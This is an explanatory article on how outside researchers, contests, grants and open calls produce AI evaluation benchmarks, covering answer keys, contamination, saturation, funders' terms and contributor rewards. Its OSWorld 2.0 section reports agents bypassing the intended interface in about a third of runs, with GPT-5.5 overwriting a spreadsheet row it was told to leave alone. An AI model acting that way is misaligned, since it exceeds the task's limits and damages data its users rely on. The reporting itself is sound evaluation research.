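# Crowdsourced and third-party creation of AI evaluation benchmarks

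## What an AI benchmark is and who builds one

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing AI systems. Most benchmarks for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, resemble written exams. A model is given hundreds or thousands of questions, and its published score is the percentage it answers correctly. Developers report these scores when they release a model, and customers and governments consult them when deciding what to buy or regulate. AI companies build some of these tests. Many of the rest come from outside those companies, from university researchers, non-profit organisations, paid specialists, and volunteers who may contribute a single question.

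Nearly 1,000 contributors wrote the questions for Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known AI benchmark, after its organisers issued an open call with a prize pool. FrontierMath, another well-known benchmark, is a set of mathematics problems that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, commissioned from the research organisation Epoch AI.

The field has no settled vocabulary. In its 2026 guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, uses "evaluation" to mean a set of tasks. The guide notes that others call this a "benchmark" and keep "evaluation" for the whole activity of testing. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked readers of its draft guide, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which terms the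 field should standardise.

### From one question to a published percentage

In an invented example, a historian of Baltic trade writes a question for researchers who are collecting hard ones: "A toll clerk at this port recorded 14 lasts of rye in 1620. How many litres was that?" A last was a unit of bulk cargo whose size varied from town to town. At this port it held 60 bushels of 35 litres each, so the answer is 14 × 60 × 35 = 29,400 litres. Her question is an *item*, one task in a benchmark. Her answer, 29,400 litres, is the *answer key*, the reference against which a grader scores each response.

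Answer keys take other forms when one short answer is not enough. For a programming task, the key is usually a test program that runs the model's code. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) run an open collection called the Last Translation Benchmark, in which each text comes with written rules. For an English sentence about two nurses who share a men's sprint record, a Czech translation fails if it uses *sestra*, a word for a female nurse.

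The historian submits her item through a website, along with a worked solution, her name and her university. The site sends the item to several current models, which use the 56-bushel last of a better-known port nearby and answer 27,440 litres. Because they are wrong, the item passes the site's *difficulty filter*, a rule that accepts an item only if current models fail it.

A human reviewer then spots a problem. Some clerks heaped the grain in the bushel and others levelled it off at the rim, and a heaped bushel holds more, so the historian's original question has two defensible answers. This is a *key error*, a term that covers both wrong reference answers and wording that allows no single right answer. She adds the word "levelled" and the question passes review. An arithmetic slip in her key would have been harder to catch, because models that answered correctly would be marked wrong and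 the question would easily pass the difficulty filter. Programming tests have the same weakness. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) relays OpenAI's finding that test programs in SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, reject code that works.

The organisers have 2,200 items. They publish 2,000 and keep 200 as a *held-out set*, meaning items hidden from the public, or from one particular developer, to detect whether a model was trained on the test. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes the same arrangement, with 2,500 public questions and a private set.

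To score its new model, a company needs a *harness*, the software that presents the items to the model, gives it any tools it may use and records the result. In Humanity's Last Exam, a standard instruction tells the model to reason first and then state a final answer. A second model compares that answer with the key and allows for equivalent forms. If the company's model answers the historian's question with "29.4 cubic metres", this type of harness marks it correct, whereas one that looked for the string "29,400" would not. *Benchmark, Agent, and Tool-Use Harnesses for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey not yet peer-reviewed, argues that the harness now determines what a benchmark score means.

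The model gets 640 of the 2,000 public items right, and the company publishes a score of 32%. With that many items, chance alone can shift the score by about two percentage points in either direction, so a rival's score of 33% is very little evidence that the rival is better.

After a benchmark is released, someone may copy the rye question to a web forum, a developer's crawler may collect the page, and the answer may end up in the training data for next year's model. This is *contamination*, the presence of a benchmark's items or answers in a model's training data. Organisers can use the held-out set to check for it. If the new model scores 60% on the public items and 35% on the hidden ones, they have good reason to suspect contamination. They may also commission an *audit*, a systematic re-examination of the items and keys after release. If specialists rework 300 items and find 15 bad keys,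 this suggests that roughly one item in twenty is faulty.

Even a clean benchmark can stop being useful through *saturation*, when the best models score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. Phan and colleagues give the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, on which leading models had already passed 90% when the paper was written.

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a score reflects the ability that the benchmark is supposed to measure. The historian's item may be presented as a test of historical reasoning but test only whether a model has seen one obscure table of measures. Phan and colleagues write that a high score on their exam would show expert-level performance on closed questions with checkable answers, but would not by itself suggest that a model can carry out research.

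### Five ways for outsiders to take part

An *in-house benchmark* is designed and controlled by a company that also develops the models tested. HealthBench, a medical test that OpenAI designed with the help of physicians, is in-house when OpenAI reports its own models' scores on it. A *third-party benchmark* is made by people who do not work for the developer of the models tested, regardless of who funds the work. A *crowdsourced benchmark* takes its items from many contributors who answer an open call, which either a model developer or a third party can issue.

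How much outsiders control depends on the arrangement, and grant holders have a good deal of freedom. Snorkel AI, a company that sells data services, supports whole benchmarks through its Open Benchmarks Grants. It names themes in its call for proposals, *$3M in research grants*, but also welcomes "independent directions" from researchers. Its *Terms & conditions* give the grantee ownership of the benchmark and require its release under a licence that lets anyone reuse it. Under the terms, grantees receive services, such as expert data work and engineers' time, instead of cash, and the stated grant amount is the estimated value of those services.

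In a competition for whole benchmarks, the organiser fixes the categories and entrants design tests to fit them. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, ran one called SafeBench with funding from the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences. The competition's announcement, *$250K in Prizes*, set public release of code and data as the default, with case-by-case review for tests of dangerous abilities.

Contributors to an open call for single items decide only the content of their own questions, and it can be unclear who owns those questions. The Center for AI Safety's *Competition Terms*, for a question contest that Scale AI sponsored and helped to judge, require entrants to own the copyright in what they submit but contain no clause on who owns it afterwards. In a commission, the sponsor and builder can settle these matters by contract before work begins. A public code repository needs no contract with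 a sponsor. Anyone may propose a task, and maintainers decide whether to merge it, as they did for BIG-bench, a large shared collection of language tasks.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the subject | Who pays | Who owns the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant for a whole benchmark (Open Benchmarks Grants) | The applicant, with themes suggested by the funder | Snorkel AI, in services | The grantee, who must release it under an open licence |
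| Competition for whole benchmarks (SafeBench) | The organiser sets categories; the entrant picks the test | Schmidt Sciences | No transfer to the organiser announced; code and data public by default |
| Open call for single items (Humanity's Last Exam, Last Translation Benchmark) | The organisers set the scope; the contributor picks the question | Scale AI sponsored the prizes for the exam; the translation project offers authorship | Entrants own copyright at entry in the exam's contest; the translation data carry an open licence |
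| Commission (FrontierMath) | Sponsor and builder, by agreement | The sponsor | Whoever the contract names, which can be the sponsor |
| Public code repository (BIG-bench) | The contributor, subject to the maintainers | Usually nobody pays contributors | Usually the contributors, under the repository's open licence |

These arrangements developed over about six years. In 2020 Meta, then called Facebook, launched Dynabench, a platform where people try to write items that a current model will get wrong. BIG-bench followed soon after, with tasks from several hundred researchers. Prizes and commissions became prominent in 2024, when SafeBench opened in March and both FrontierMath and the call for Humanity's Last Exam appeared later in the year. SafeBench closed in 2025 with eight winners from nearly one hundred submissions, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*. Snorkel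 AI launched its grants in February 2026, and Snorkel AI (2026) reported in July that it had received hundreds of applications. Google ran a competition in March and April 2026. The first numbered version of the Last Translation Benchmark came out that September, and the project continued to take contributions.

### Why companies and funders turn to outsiders

Some benchmark questions have to be written by specialists whom no AI company is likely to employ. One question in Humanity's Last Exam asks how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. Another asks for the closed syllables in a verse of Psalm 104, according to recent research on a medieval tradition of Hebrew pronunciation. Zouhar and colleagues make the same case for translation, arguing that their contributors know dialects and registers from daily life and that a small team of annotators cannot reproduce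 that knowledge. AI Engineer (2026) states a similar principle in its summary of a conference talk about Google's competition, which is that contributors can bring knowledge a laboratory cannot supply by itself.

Open calls also bring in many contributions. The contributors to Humanity's Last Exam came from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries and covered over a hundred subjects. The Last Translation Benchmark has 3,456 inputs across 109 languages from 260 contributors. A company would have to find such a wide range of people before hiring them directly, while an open call lets contributors come forward themselves. But outsiders often lack money and engineering support, which Snorkel AI's *Closing the Evaluation Gap in Agentic AI* gives as the reason for its grants.

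Third parties also offer independence. Customers have little reason to trust a company's test results if the company wrote the test, ran it and graded it. The International Network calls third-party evaluators "crucial" to trusted adoption of AI, but its guide is for organisations that run tests and doesn't cover how to build one. An outside evaluator may well be using a benchmark that somebody else designed, so the benchmark may not be independent even if the evaluator is.

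And old tests wear out. Phan and colleagues released their exam when the best model they list scored 13.4%, on the text-only questions, and they already thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025. Akhtar and colleagues tried to measure how common saturation is across 60 benchmarks. They compare the best score on each benchmark, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅, and ask whether the gap is larger than chance would produce. For a test with n items they estimate the standard error of the gap as

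SE = √[ s₁(1 − s₁)/√n + s₅(1 − s₅)/√n ]

and define a saturation index, exp(−((s₁ − s₅)/SE)²). It approaches 1 when the leading models are indistinguishable and 0 when they are far apart. Take a test of 2,500 items on which the best model scores 90% and the fifth 87%. The standard error comes to 6.4 percentage points, the gap is about half of that, and the index is 0.80. Akhtar and colleagues count anything from 0.7 upwards as high, and 29 of their 60 benchmarks reach it.

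That count depends heavily on one choice in the formula. The textbook standard error divides by n, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by √n so that a few enormous benchmarks do not dominate the results. With n instead, the standard error in the example falls to 0.9 points and the index drops to almost zero. In their sensitivity check, the two versions rank the benchmarks in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3% of benchmarks stay in the same band. The index can also be high when all the leading models score badly, in which case better models may make progress again. The claim that nearly half are saturated is therefore uncertain, and the ranking deserves more trust.

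In the study's sample of 60 benchmarks, crowdsourced benchmarks were more often saturated than expert-curated ones. The crowdsourced benchmarks were also older, but the expert-curated ones resisted saturation better at comparable ages. This gives funders some reason to pay experts to write test items, although the sample is too small to cleanly separate the effect of age from that of authorship.

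### "Third-party", "crowdsourced" and "independent"

"Third-party" describes who designed a benchmark, and "crowdsourced" describes where its items came from. "Independent" means that no one with a stake in the scores pays for the test, owns it or sees it early. People often use these terms interchangeably.

A company can run an open call, as Meta did with Dynabench while developing its own language models. Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI* invites the public to design tests of five mental abilities, such as attention and learning, and offers $200,000 in prizes. People outside Google design the entries, so they are third-party benchmarks for Google's models. But Google chose the five abilities, pays the winners, and sells models that such tests will measure.

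An outside body can also take money from a company whose models it tests, as Epoch AI did for FrontierMath. Humanity's Last Exam has a less direct tie to model developers. Neither of its organisers developed the models in its first results, but one of them, Scale AI, sells training data to companies that do. People who study benchmarks can have ties too. Akhtar and colleagues disclose that some of them contributed to models or evaluations in their sample.

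A public agency with no model to sell avoids some of these conflicts, though it may offer less at first. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a voluntary program in which NIST tests models on data their developers have not seen. The first phase accepts only a limited number of outside evaluation tasks, and NIST warns against drawing strong conclusions from the early scores.

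## Grants and competitions for building whole benchmarks

A team can apply for a grant before starting work on a whole benchmark, or build the benchmark first and enter it in a contest. If the project fails, most of the loss falls on the funder under a grant but on the team in a contest. This affects who takes part and how ambitious their benchmarks are.

### How Snorkel AI's grants work

Snorkel AI launched its Open Benchmarks Grants with a commitment of $3 million. Its call focused mainly on *agents*, AI systems that carry out a task by operating software over many steps, and described how existing tests are easier than real work. A real codebase comes with company policies, screenshots from chat threads and unreliable tools. Real jobs also last longer. An agent setting up a new business customer over several weeks might make a poor technical choice early on that causes a fault only visible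 at launch. The end product may be a strategy report, whose quality no automatic test can settle.

Snorkel AI takes applications continuously from researchers, laboratories and engineers, who apply with a short form. It started reviewing applications on 1 March 2026 and planned to select projects every quarter. Its application page, *Funding the next wave of frontier benchmarks*, lists a steering committee of six people who advise on proposals, and the company says it does not direct their decisions.

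The committee has ties to both Snorkel and the applicants. One member, Chris Ré, co-founded the company. Others work at Stanford and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, which helped build three of the first six projects Snorkel announced. Some overlap is hard to avoid because few people know how to build good tests of agents, but the page gives no rule for members connected to an applicant.

None of the $3 million is cash, although Snorkel promised "funding" in its launch announcement and used the same word in a July press release. A grantee can't use the award to pay a doctoral student or buy records from a hospital. Grantees get data work, engineers' time and credits for outside platforms from partners including Hugging Face, which hosts models and data sets, and Together AI, which rents out computing power. They cannot transfer the credits or redeem them for money, and Snorkel can end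 a team's participation at any time. Because the $3 million is an estimated value, it is hard to compare with the same sum from a foundation. A team that mainly needs specialists to write tasks may not mind the lack of cash.

The programme requires an open release, and its terms suggest standard licences, such as MIT or Apache 2.0 for software and CC BY 4.0 for data. The team keeps ownership of its papers and earlier work. It acknowledges Snorkel in its papers, or names Snorkel's researchers as co-authors if they contributed enough. The team must also check that its university permits the release, and stop work if a dispute over ownership arises.

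Snorkel's terms make no explicit exception for a held-out set, which could be a problem for a team that wants one. Snorkel may be flexible in practice. It supports Agents' Last Exam, which has a public portion, and this suggests that the builders are holding other tasks back.

### What other funders ask for

By November 2023, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, had opened a call for benchmarks of language-model agents. It expected to make grants of $300,000 to $3 million over six months to two years, including the cost of computing and access to models. Anyone could apply, including teams inside companies. From April 2024, applicants first submitted a statement of no more than 300 words.

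Open Philanthropy was stricter about subject than about eligibility. It wanted early warning of agents that could replace people in major professions, cause large-scale destruction or greatly speed up research. Each project had to deliver a set of tasks in which an agent acts on an outside environment, and results for at least one agent. Sets of exam questions and tests of whether agents refuse harmful requests did not qualify.

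Open Philanthropy preferred projects that drew tasks from real professions and whose hardest tasks would take a human expert at least a few hours. It also wanted scores to rise gradually as models improved, because scores on several earlier benchmarks had jumped from below 10% to above 50% in a short time. It suggested giving partial credit and mixing simple tasks, such as changing one feature in a small program, with hard ones, such as reorganising a large codebase. It held games to a higher standard because it is unclear what a given level of skill at chess, for example, implies for the wider economy. It judged that the benefits of such benchmarks outweighed the risk of speeding up the development of dangerous AI.

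Open Philanthropy issued a broader call, open until 1 April 2025, with grants of $200,000 to $5 million. It asked for tests of AI abilities that bear on global catastrophes, ideally hard enough to take world-class experts several days. It also offered to fund research on how abilities change as models grow and on ways to give outside evaluators secure access to models. Open Philanthropy argued that governments need reliable measurements of AI and worried that current methods were not mature enough to provide them.

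One commenter on the announcement doubted that more tests of this kind would help, arguing that benchmarks like Cybench, which tests hacking skills, and RE-Bench, which tests AI research skills, could not inform any decision. Open Philanthropy's side replied that both benchmarks were useful but imperfect, and conceded that the tests would have to become harder and more robust. It also pointed out that AI companies' safety policies and wider governance proposals already draw on such results. This shows demand for the results, but people can rely on a measurement that is not good enough for the purpose.

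In 2024, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, invited outside proposals for evaluations on subjects it had chosen. *A new initiative for developing third-party model evaluations* first lists abilities that Anthropic's safety policy treats as warning signs, such as carrying out sophisticated cyberattacks or helping someone develop a biological weapon. Anthropic also asked for tens of thousands of science questions and tasks that would challenge graduate students. Successful applicants could consult Anthropic's specialist teams while refining their tests.

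In the announcement, Anthropic draws on its own failures to advise builders to write one to five questions, run a model on them and read its full responses before writing more, because this often reveals that the questions are too easy or measure the wrong thing. Other things being equal, Anthropic prefers a test with 1,000 or 10,000 items to one with 100. The announcement mentions "a range of funding options" but doesn't state an amount or licence terms.

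Innovate UK, a government agency that supports business research, ran its *Frontier AI Benchmarking Datasets* competition in April and May 2026 with openly commercial aims. It offered at least £4.5 million for projects in health and life sciences or advanced materials, each with total costs between £500,000 and £750,000. Only a UK business or a research and technology organisation could lead a project, though universities could join. At least one small or medium-sized company had to claim part of the grant. Companies also had to pay part of their own costs. For example, a small company with costs of £300,000 could claim up to £210,000. Innovate UK told applicants that, judging by similar competitions, they might have a 10% chance of success.

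Innovate UK requires each team to produce a large annotated data set and release a representative sample of it as an open benchmark, with the software needed to run it. The team can sell licences to the full data set, and Innovate UK rejects proposals that do not estimate the size of their market. These rules give companies with valuable data a reason to take part, but they could also weaken the benchmark. A developer that buys the full data set can train on material from the same source as the open test, so its score will partly reflect access to that data.

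| Sponsor | Sum | Who chooses the subject | What the team delivers | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snorkel AI, Open Benchmarks Grants (2026) | $3 million at launch, all in services and credits | The applicant, with themes suggested by Snorkel | A data set, benchmark or paper | Open licence required |
| Open Philanthropy, benchmarks for agents (2023) | $300,000 to $3 million a grant | The applicant, within consequential real-world tasks | A set of tasks and results for at least one agent | No licence among the eligibility conditions |
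| Open Philanthropy, capability evaluations (2025) | $200,000 to $5 million a grant | The applicant, within three areas | Tests, research on testing, or tools for outside access | No licence terms in the announcement |
| Anthropic, third-party evaluations (2024) | Not stated | Anthropic sets the priorities | Tests, or tools for building them | No licence terms in the announcement |
| Innovate UK, benchmarking data sets (2026) | At least £4.5 million in total | Innovate UK sets two themes | An open benchmark and a larger data set | Benchmark open; full data set available under licence |

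The funding calls from Open Philanthropy, Anthropic and Innovate UK do not list recipients, so they cannot be used to judge what the money achieved. Innovate UK's projects were due to start in September 2026 and must run for at least six months, so their benchmarks are unlikely to be finished before 2027.

### What Snorkel's grants have produced

In July 2026, Snorkel AI named six projects supported by its grants, three of which update existing benchmarks. One is a repaired version of Terminal-Bench, a test of agents that work by typing commands, with 28 tasks corrected. Another is Frontier-Bench, a harder successor to Terminal-Bench. The third, OSWorld 2.0, is the sequel to a well-known test of agents that operate a desktop computer.

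The other three projects are newer. Continual Learning Bench measures whether an agent improves over a series of related tasks. SlopCode Bench tracks how a program's quality declines when an agent keeps modifying its own code. Agents' Last Exam covers professional work in 55 fields. By July, over 300 industry experts had contributed more than 1,500 of its target of 5,000 tasks. According to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), agents taking Agents' Last Exam work with real software, and automatic rules or a judging model compare the agents' files with hidden reference versions.

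It is hard to say how much of this the grants caused. Snorkel's announcement does not list what each team received. Snorkel began its reviews in March 2026, and OSWorld 2.0 came out on 24 June with over a hundred elaborate tasks, so the project was probably well under way before any help arrived.

### OSWorld 2.0

In one task from OSWorld 2.0, an agent has to claim travel expenses through an outdated company website. It must find the right account codes in a guide, collect receipts from an email inbox, match them with charges on a bank statement, and get the employee's details from an old report. A new email may arrive partway through and change what the claim should contain. If the evidence is inconsistent, the agent should ask the user before submitting the claim.

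The benchmark has 108 tasks of this kind. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a paper by XLANG Lab and collaborators, estimates that the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes in the first OSWorld. The team built copies of 31 web services, including email, banking and team chat, so that every agent faces the same conditions and changes to live websites can't affect the test. A language model plays the user and answers questions using only a fixed set of facts supplied by the team.

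XLANG Lab tried several ways of finding tasks but had little success with outsiders. Interviews with practitioners produced good ideas but cost too much to repeat on a large scale. Questionnaires were quick to send out, but respondents misjudged how complex a task should be and rarely answered follow-up questions. Tasks proposed by a language model tended to have unrealistic files and combine unrelated steps.

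A small group of annotators trained by the team created about 90% of the final tasks. They learned unfamiliar software from tutorials and manuals, found workflows in online discussions and their own experience, and wrote the instructions, files and scoring code. This kept the tasks consistent, but many of them reflect an informed outsider's idea of a job, and an engineer who uses the software every day might do the work differently.

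When the agent stops, a program compares the state of the computer with a list of checkpoints, 27 per task on average. The order of the agent's actions doesn't matter. Ordinary code does most of the checks. A language model does the rest using yes-or-no checklists, for example to decide whether an email suits its context, and these checks account for 11.5% of all available points. Each run gets a partial score, which is the share of points earned, and a binary score, which counts only tasks completed in full. An agent that passes 25 of 27 equally weighted checkpoints gets a partial score of 93% and a binary score of zero.

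A scoring program with so many checkpoints can easily be wrong, so two people completed each task and several agents attempted it. The builders looked for points that an agent could earn without doing the job. For example, if a task asks for the shortest walking route but the program checks only the places along the way, a driving route would pass. They also looked for correct work that the program rejected, perhaps over a harmless formatting difference, and removed tasks they could not fix.

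In the first results, from June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, completing 20.6% of the tasks in full. It had scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the earlier benchmark. Its partial score on the new tasks was 54.8%, so it often did much of a job without finishing. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% and had a partial score of 49.5%. With only 108 tasks, chance can move a score near 20% by almost eight percentage points in either direction. The results are therefore strong evidence that the tasks were hard for both models, but weaker evidence about which model was better.

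Longer tasks were harder to complete. GPT-5.5 and an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, finished between 20% and 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. None of the models in that comparison finished any task of more than 163 minutes. But 44% of the tasks that take a person under half an hour were also hard for the agents. For example, a person can easily close a moving pop-up window, but an agent that works from occasional screenshots will often click where the button used to be.

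In about a third of 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, the agent also bypassed the visible interface, which the benchmark was meant to test. On a purchase-order task, GPT-5.5 edited a spreadsheet's underlying file directly and overwrote a row it was supposed to leave alone.

Because the team released the whole environment, other researchers can run the benchmark, but they may run it differently. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes a system that uses typed commands as well as the mouse and keyboard actions that the main official results typically rely on alone. Its developers also used the same model as agent, judge and simulated user, while XLANG Lab used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge and simulated user throughout. The judge decides only a small share of the points, so this difference may not affect the totals much, but a higher score from the new system could still come from the extra tools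 or a more lenient judge.

### The DeepMind and Kaggle hackathon

Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, and Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data-science contests, opened a competition on 17 March 2026 that gave entrants a month to build a benchmark. The five tracks, taken from a DeepMind framework of ten mental abilities, were learning, attention, social cognition, executive functions (such as planning and impulse control) and metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking). Half of the $200,000 in prize money was for the two best entries in each track, at $10,000 each, and the other half was for four grand prizes of $25,000. One entrant, in *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), describes the premise as a concern that general benchmarks mix up recall with reasoning, which makes it hard to tell whether a model is solving a new problem or repeating a familiar pattern.

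Entrants built their tests on Kaggle's website and ran them there on a selection of leading models. Kang and Aaron (2026), who work on benchmarks at Kaggle, say in their talk *Agentic Evaluations at Scale* that this is fairer, because having to pay five model providers separately would exclude poorer contributors. They also report that judging originality still takes human experts, and that getting those experts to agree is hard. Google's announcement gives no judging criteria. Neither the announcement nor the talk gives the number of entries, so the odds of winning are unknown.

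Turn Bench, a set of simple games by a team of two, was one of the winners in the executive-functions track. In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, one of its builders explains that they started with metacognition. Asking a model how confident it is seemed unreliable to him, so he considered having it bet on its answers and inferring its confidence from the stakes. This led him to games in general, and he looked for ones with simple rules and a clear winning strategy, so that a loss would point to a specific weakness. The team entered both tracks and won a prize only for the games.

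In the farming games, a player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that will produce them automatically. The goal changes partway through, so a good player may have to change plans. In one run, a small Claude model had spent five days on a farm that could no longer be ready in time. It described this as a critical mistake but kept building the farm. The other games are battles between teams of three creatures. The player has to learn by trial which creature beats which, and in some versions the rules reverse halfway through.

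Running the games was expensive. Eight versions with 100 scenarios each make 800 games per model, or 16,000 replies at 20 turns a game, many of them several paragraphs long. The builder shortened the instructions and had the software end a game as soon as the model could no longer win. In the farming games, it also awarded a win once the model had switched to the right strategy. In his experience such models almost always went on to win, but the score no longer tests whether they would. Kaggle raised his computing allowance so he could finish.

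Turn Bench's builder thinks a good test should either closely resemble the work people want a model to do or give stable results when the instructions are reworded, and he says Turn Bench does neither. It also falls well short of Google's own plan for measuring these abilities, which would compare models with a demographically representative sample of adults. Turn Bench had five human testers, who all found the games easy. A month is probably too short to recruit a proper sample, so this shortfall may be due more to the contest's timetable than to the team.

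The results were due on 1 June. *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, an opinion piece from nocode.tech, reports that one grand prize went to GAUGE, a test of whether models recognise their own uncertainty. It also relays complaints from an online forum that another winning entry was obviously AI-generated, but it doesn't name the entry or offer any evidence, so the complaints remain unverified. A benchmark could still be sound even if a model wrote the text of the entry, and the judges' criteria would help show whether they checked for soundness.

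### Two earlier contests

In 2022, a group of AI researchers ran the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse, the reverse of the usual pattern. They offered up to $250,000, including a top prize of $100,000. Entrants submitted a set of examples and explained why the effect mattered. The organisers then tried the examples on several families of models, some of which entrants could not test themselves. One winning task asks a model to end a famous saying with an unusual word. Larger models are more likely to ignore the instruction and finish the saying in the familiar way.

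The organisers received 99 entries. Eleven won the lowest prize, $5,000, and none met the criteria for a larger one. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google then tested the eleven winning tasks on models of up to 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), trained with about five times as much computation as those in the contest. As the models grew, performance kept falling on only four tasks. It fell and then recovered on six, and improved on one.

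The winning entries had therefore identified real weaknesses, but most of these appeared only in models within a certain size range. A contest that rewards a striking pattern in current models will tend to select tasks that happen to fit those models, and the organisers could not test the winners on models they didn't have.

The Center for AI Safety's SafeBench competition invited benchmarks in four categories, without requiring a particular result: robustness to attack, monitoring of models, alignment with human intentions, and uses of AI for safety. It awarded $250,000 in total, as three prizes of $50,000 and five of $20,000. One winner was Cybench, the hacking test in the dispute over Open Philanthropy's call. Open Philanthropy had praised Cybench as a challenging test before the prizes were announced, which supports the judges' choice but also suggests that the benchmark would have existed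 without the prize.

### Who bears the cost

An unsuccessful grant applicant loses only the time spent applying, which can range from a few hours for a 300-word statement to several weeks for a consortium with a budget and a licensing plan, while a losing contest entrant has already built the benchmark. SafeBench's prize money averaged roughly $2,500 per entry. Running Claude Opus 4.8 once through OSWorld 2.0 cost about $72 a task, or $7,800 for all 108. That would use up most of a $10,000 track award from Google, without counting any pay for the people who write the tasks. A contest of this size can attract small benchmarks, or larger ones that have other funding, but few teams could afford to build something like OSWorld 2.0 in the hope of winning.

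A funder that pays in advance has to guess who will deliver, and past work is the easiest thing to judge. This may be why three of Snorkel's first six projects were new versions of established benchmarks, though the sample is small and the best proposals may simply have come from experienced teams. Contest judges see a finished benchmark, so they can give a prize to people with no record in the field. They can also refuse to pay for disappointing work, as the Inverse Scaling Prize did with its larger awards, whereas a funder has usually spent much of its money by the time it sees the result.

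Contests are less suited to maintaining a benchmark. Kang and Aaron note that researchers often stop updating a benchmark's results once they move on to another project. A prize for a finished entry gives its builders little reason to return and repair faulty tasks a year later. A grant can pay for such repairs, as Snorkel's support for the 28 corrections to Terminal-Bench shows, but only if someone applies and the funder is willing to pay for maintenance.

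## What contributors receive: fees, prizes, authorship and model access

Writing a single question takes far less work than building a whole benchmark, so organisers can attract question writers with smaller rewards, such as a fee, a chance at a prize, co-authorship of a paper, or early access to a new model. The choice of reward affects who contributes and how carefully they check their submissions.

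### The prizes for Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) and Scale AI announced a $500,000 prize pool for Humanity's Last Exam in September 2024. They offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, according to CAIS's *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam*.

Phan and colleagues logged over 70,000 attempts to write a question that the models could not answer. About 13,000 questions succeeded and went on to human review, and 2,500 are in the public exam. The average return was:

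- $500,000 ÷ 13,000 ≈ $38 for each question sent to review
- $500,000 ÷ 2,500 = $200 for each published question

The $200 figure is slightly too high because questions in the private set could also win prizes. Dividing by the 70,000 attempts wouldn't give a useful average, since a writer could revise one question and try it several times.

Most writers earned nothing. A question that reached review had about a 1 in 24 chance of winning any prize and a 1 in 260 chance of winning $5,000. Even if nobody won twice, over 400 of the nearly 1,000 contributors won no prize. If a question took four hours to write, the average pay was less than $10 an hour, which is low for someone with a doctorate.

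Authorship probably explains much of the response. Anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author of the paper, and roughly one in five reviewed questions reached the public exam, so contributors were much more likely to earn authorship than a prize. Taking part also required little work from many academics, because they could reuse questions from their own non-public exams and the submission site ran the models for them. Some experts had sent in questions before the announcement, and the organisers let them compete for the prizes too.

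The large top prizes may still have helped by drawing attention to the call and attracting people who overrated their chances. CAIS and Scale AI offered money and authorship together, so it is unclear how many people would have contributed for either one alone. But BIG-bench and the Last Translation Benchmark each attracted hundreds of contributors without a comparable prize pool, which suggests that authorship can be enough.

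The two rewards encouraged different behaviour. The judges could award prizes for quality or novelty, so a writer who wanted $5,000 had reason to spend a long time on one excellent question. Authorship favoured quantity, because CAIS promised to list people with more accepted questions higher on the paper. One of the exam's contributors reports on a personal web page that 14 of their questions were accepted, 12 for the public set and two for the private one. They won $500 in total, or about $36 a question. They also report a new Erdős number of 3, meaning that three steps of co-authorship separate them from the mathematician Paul Erdős, because the mathematician Richard Stanley is a co-author of the paper.

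### What authorship is worth

BIG-bench had already shown that authorship could attract many people. Its final collection had 204 tasks from 450 authors at 132 institutions, and the paper appeared in a journal in 2023. Contributors submitted each task as a *pull request*, a proposed change to the repository that others could discuss in public before a maintainer accepted it. Ecosyste.ms' index of the repository, *GitHub / google/BIG-bench issues and pull requests*, lists 12 comments on a test of gender sensitivity in Chinese and 15 on a pair of tasks about atoms and the periodic table. Comment counts are a poor measure of review quality, but anyone who doubted a task could read what its reviewers had asked.

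MTEB, the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, also grew through pull requests. It tests embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that a computer can find texts with similar meanings, for example in a search engine. Chung, Kerboua and colleagues (2025), in *Maintaining MTEB*, count more than 170 contributors. Many joined during an expansion to over 500 tasks and 250 languages. Enevoldsen, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *MMTEB*, describe this expansion as an open collaboration of native speakers, researchers, people from industry and enthusiasts.

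With so many contributors, organisers need a rule for who counts as an author. Enevoldsen and colleagues awarded points for adding data sets, reviewing and fixing bugs. Terminal-Bench, which tests agents that type commands, has a similar system. Under its guide for new contributors, *Contributing*, a person needs six points to be considered for authorship. An accepted task earns two, so three tasks are enough. Connecting an outside benchmark to Terminal-Bench's software earns all six, and other engineering work earns between one and six. The project leads make the final decision about authors and their order. LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tests, simply invites people who add tasks to join a future paper about them.

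A points system lets contributors know in advance what they will receive for their work, but it also discourages work that has no set reward. Terminal-Bench's guide has no fixed award for reviewing someone else's task, although project leads can give extra points as they see fit. A contributor who wants to become an author quickly will therefore write tasks or code. Tasks earn points only when the maintainers accept them, so contributors have a reason to meet the published requirements.

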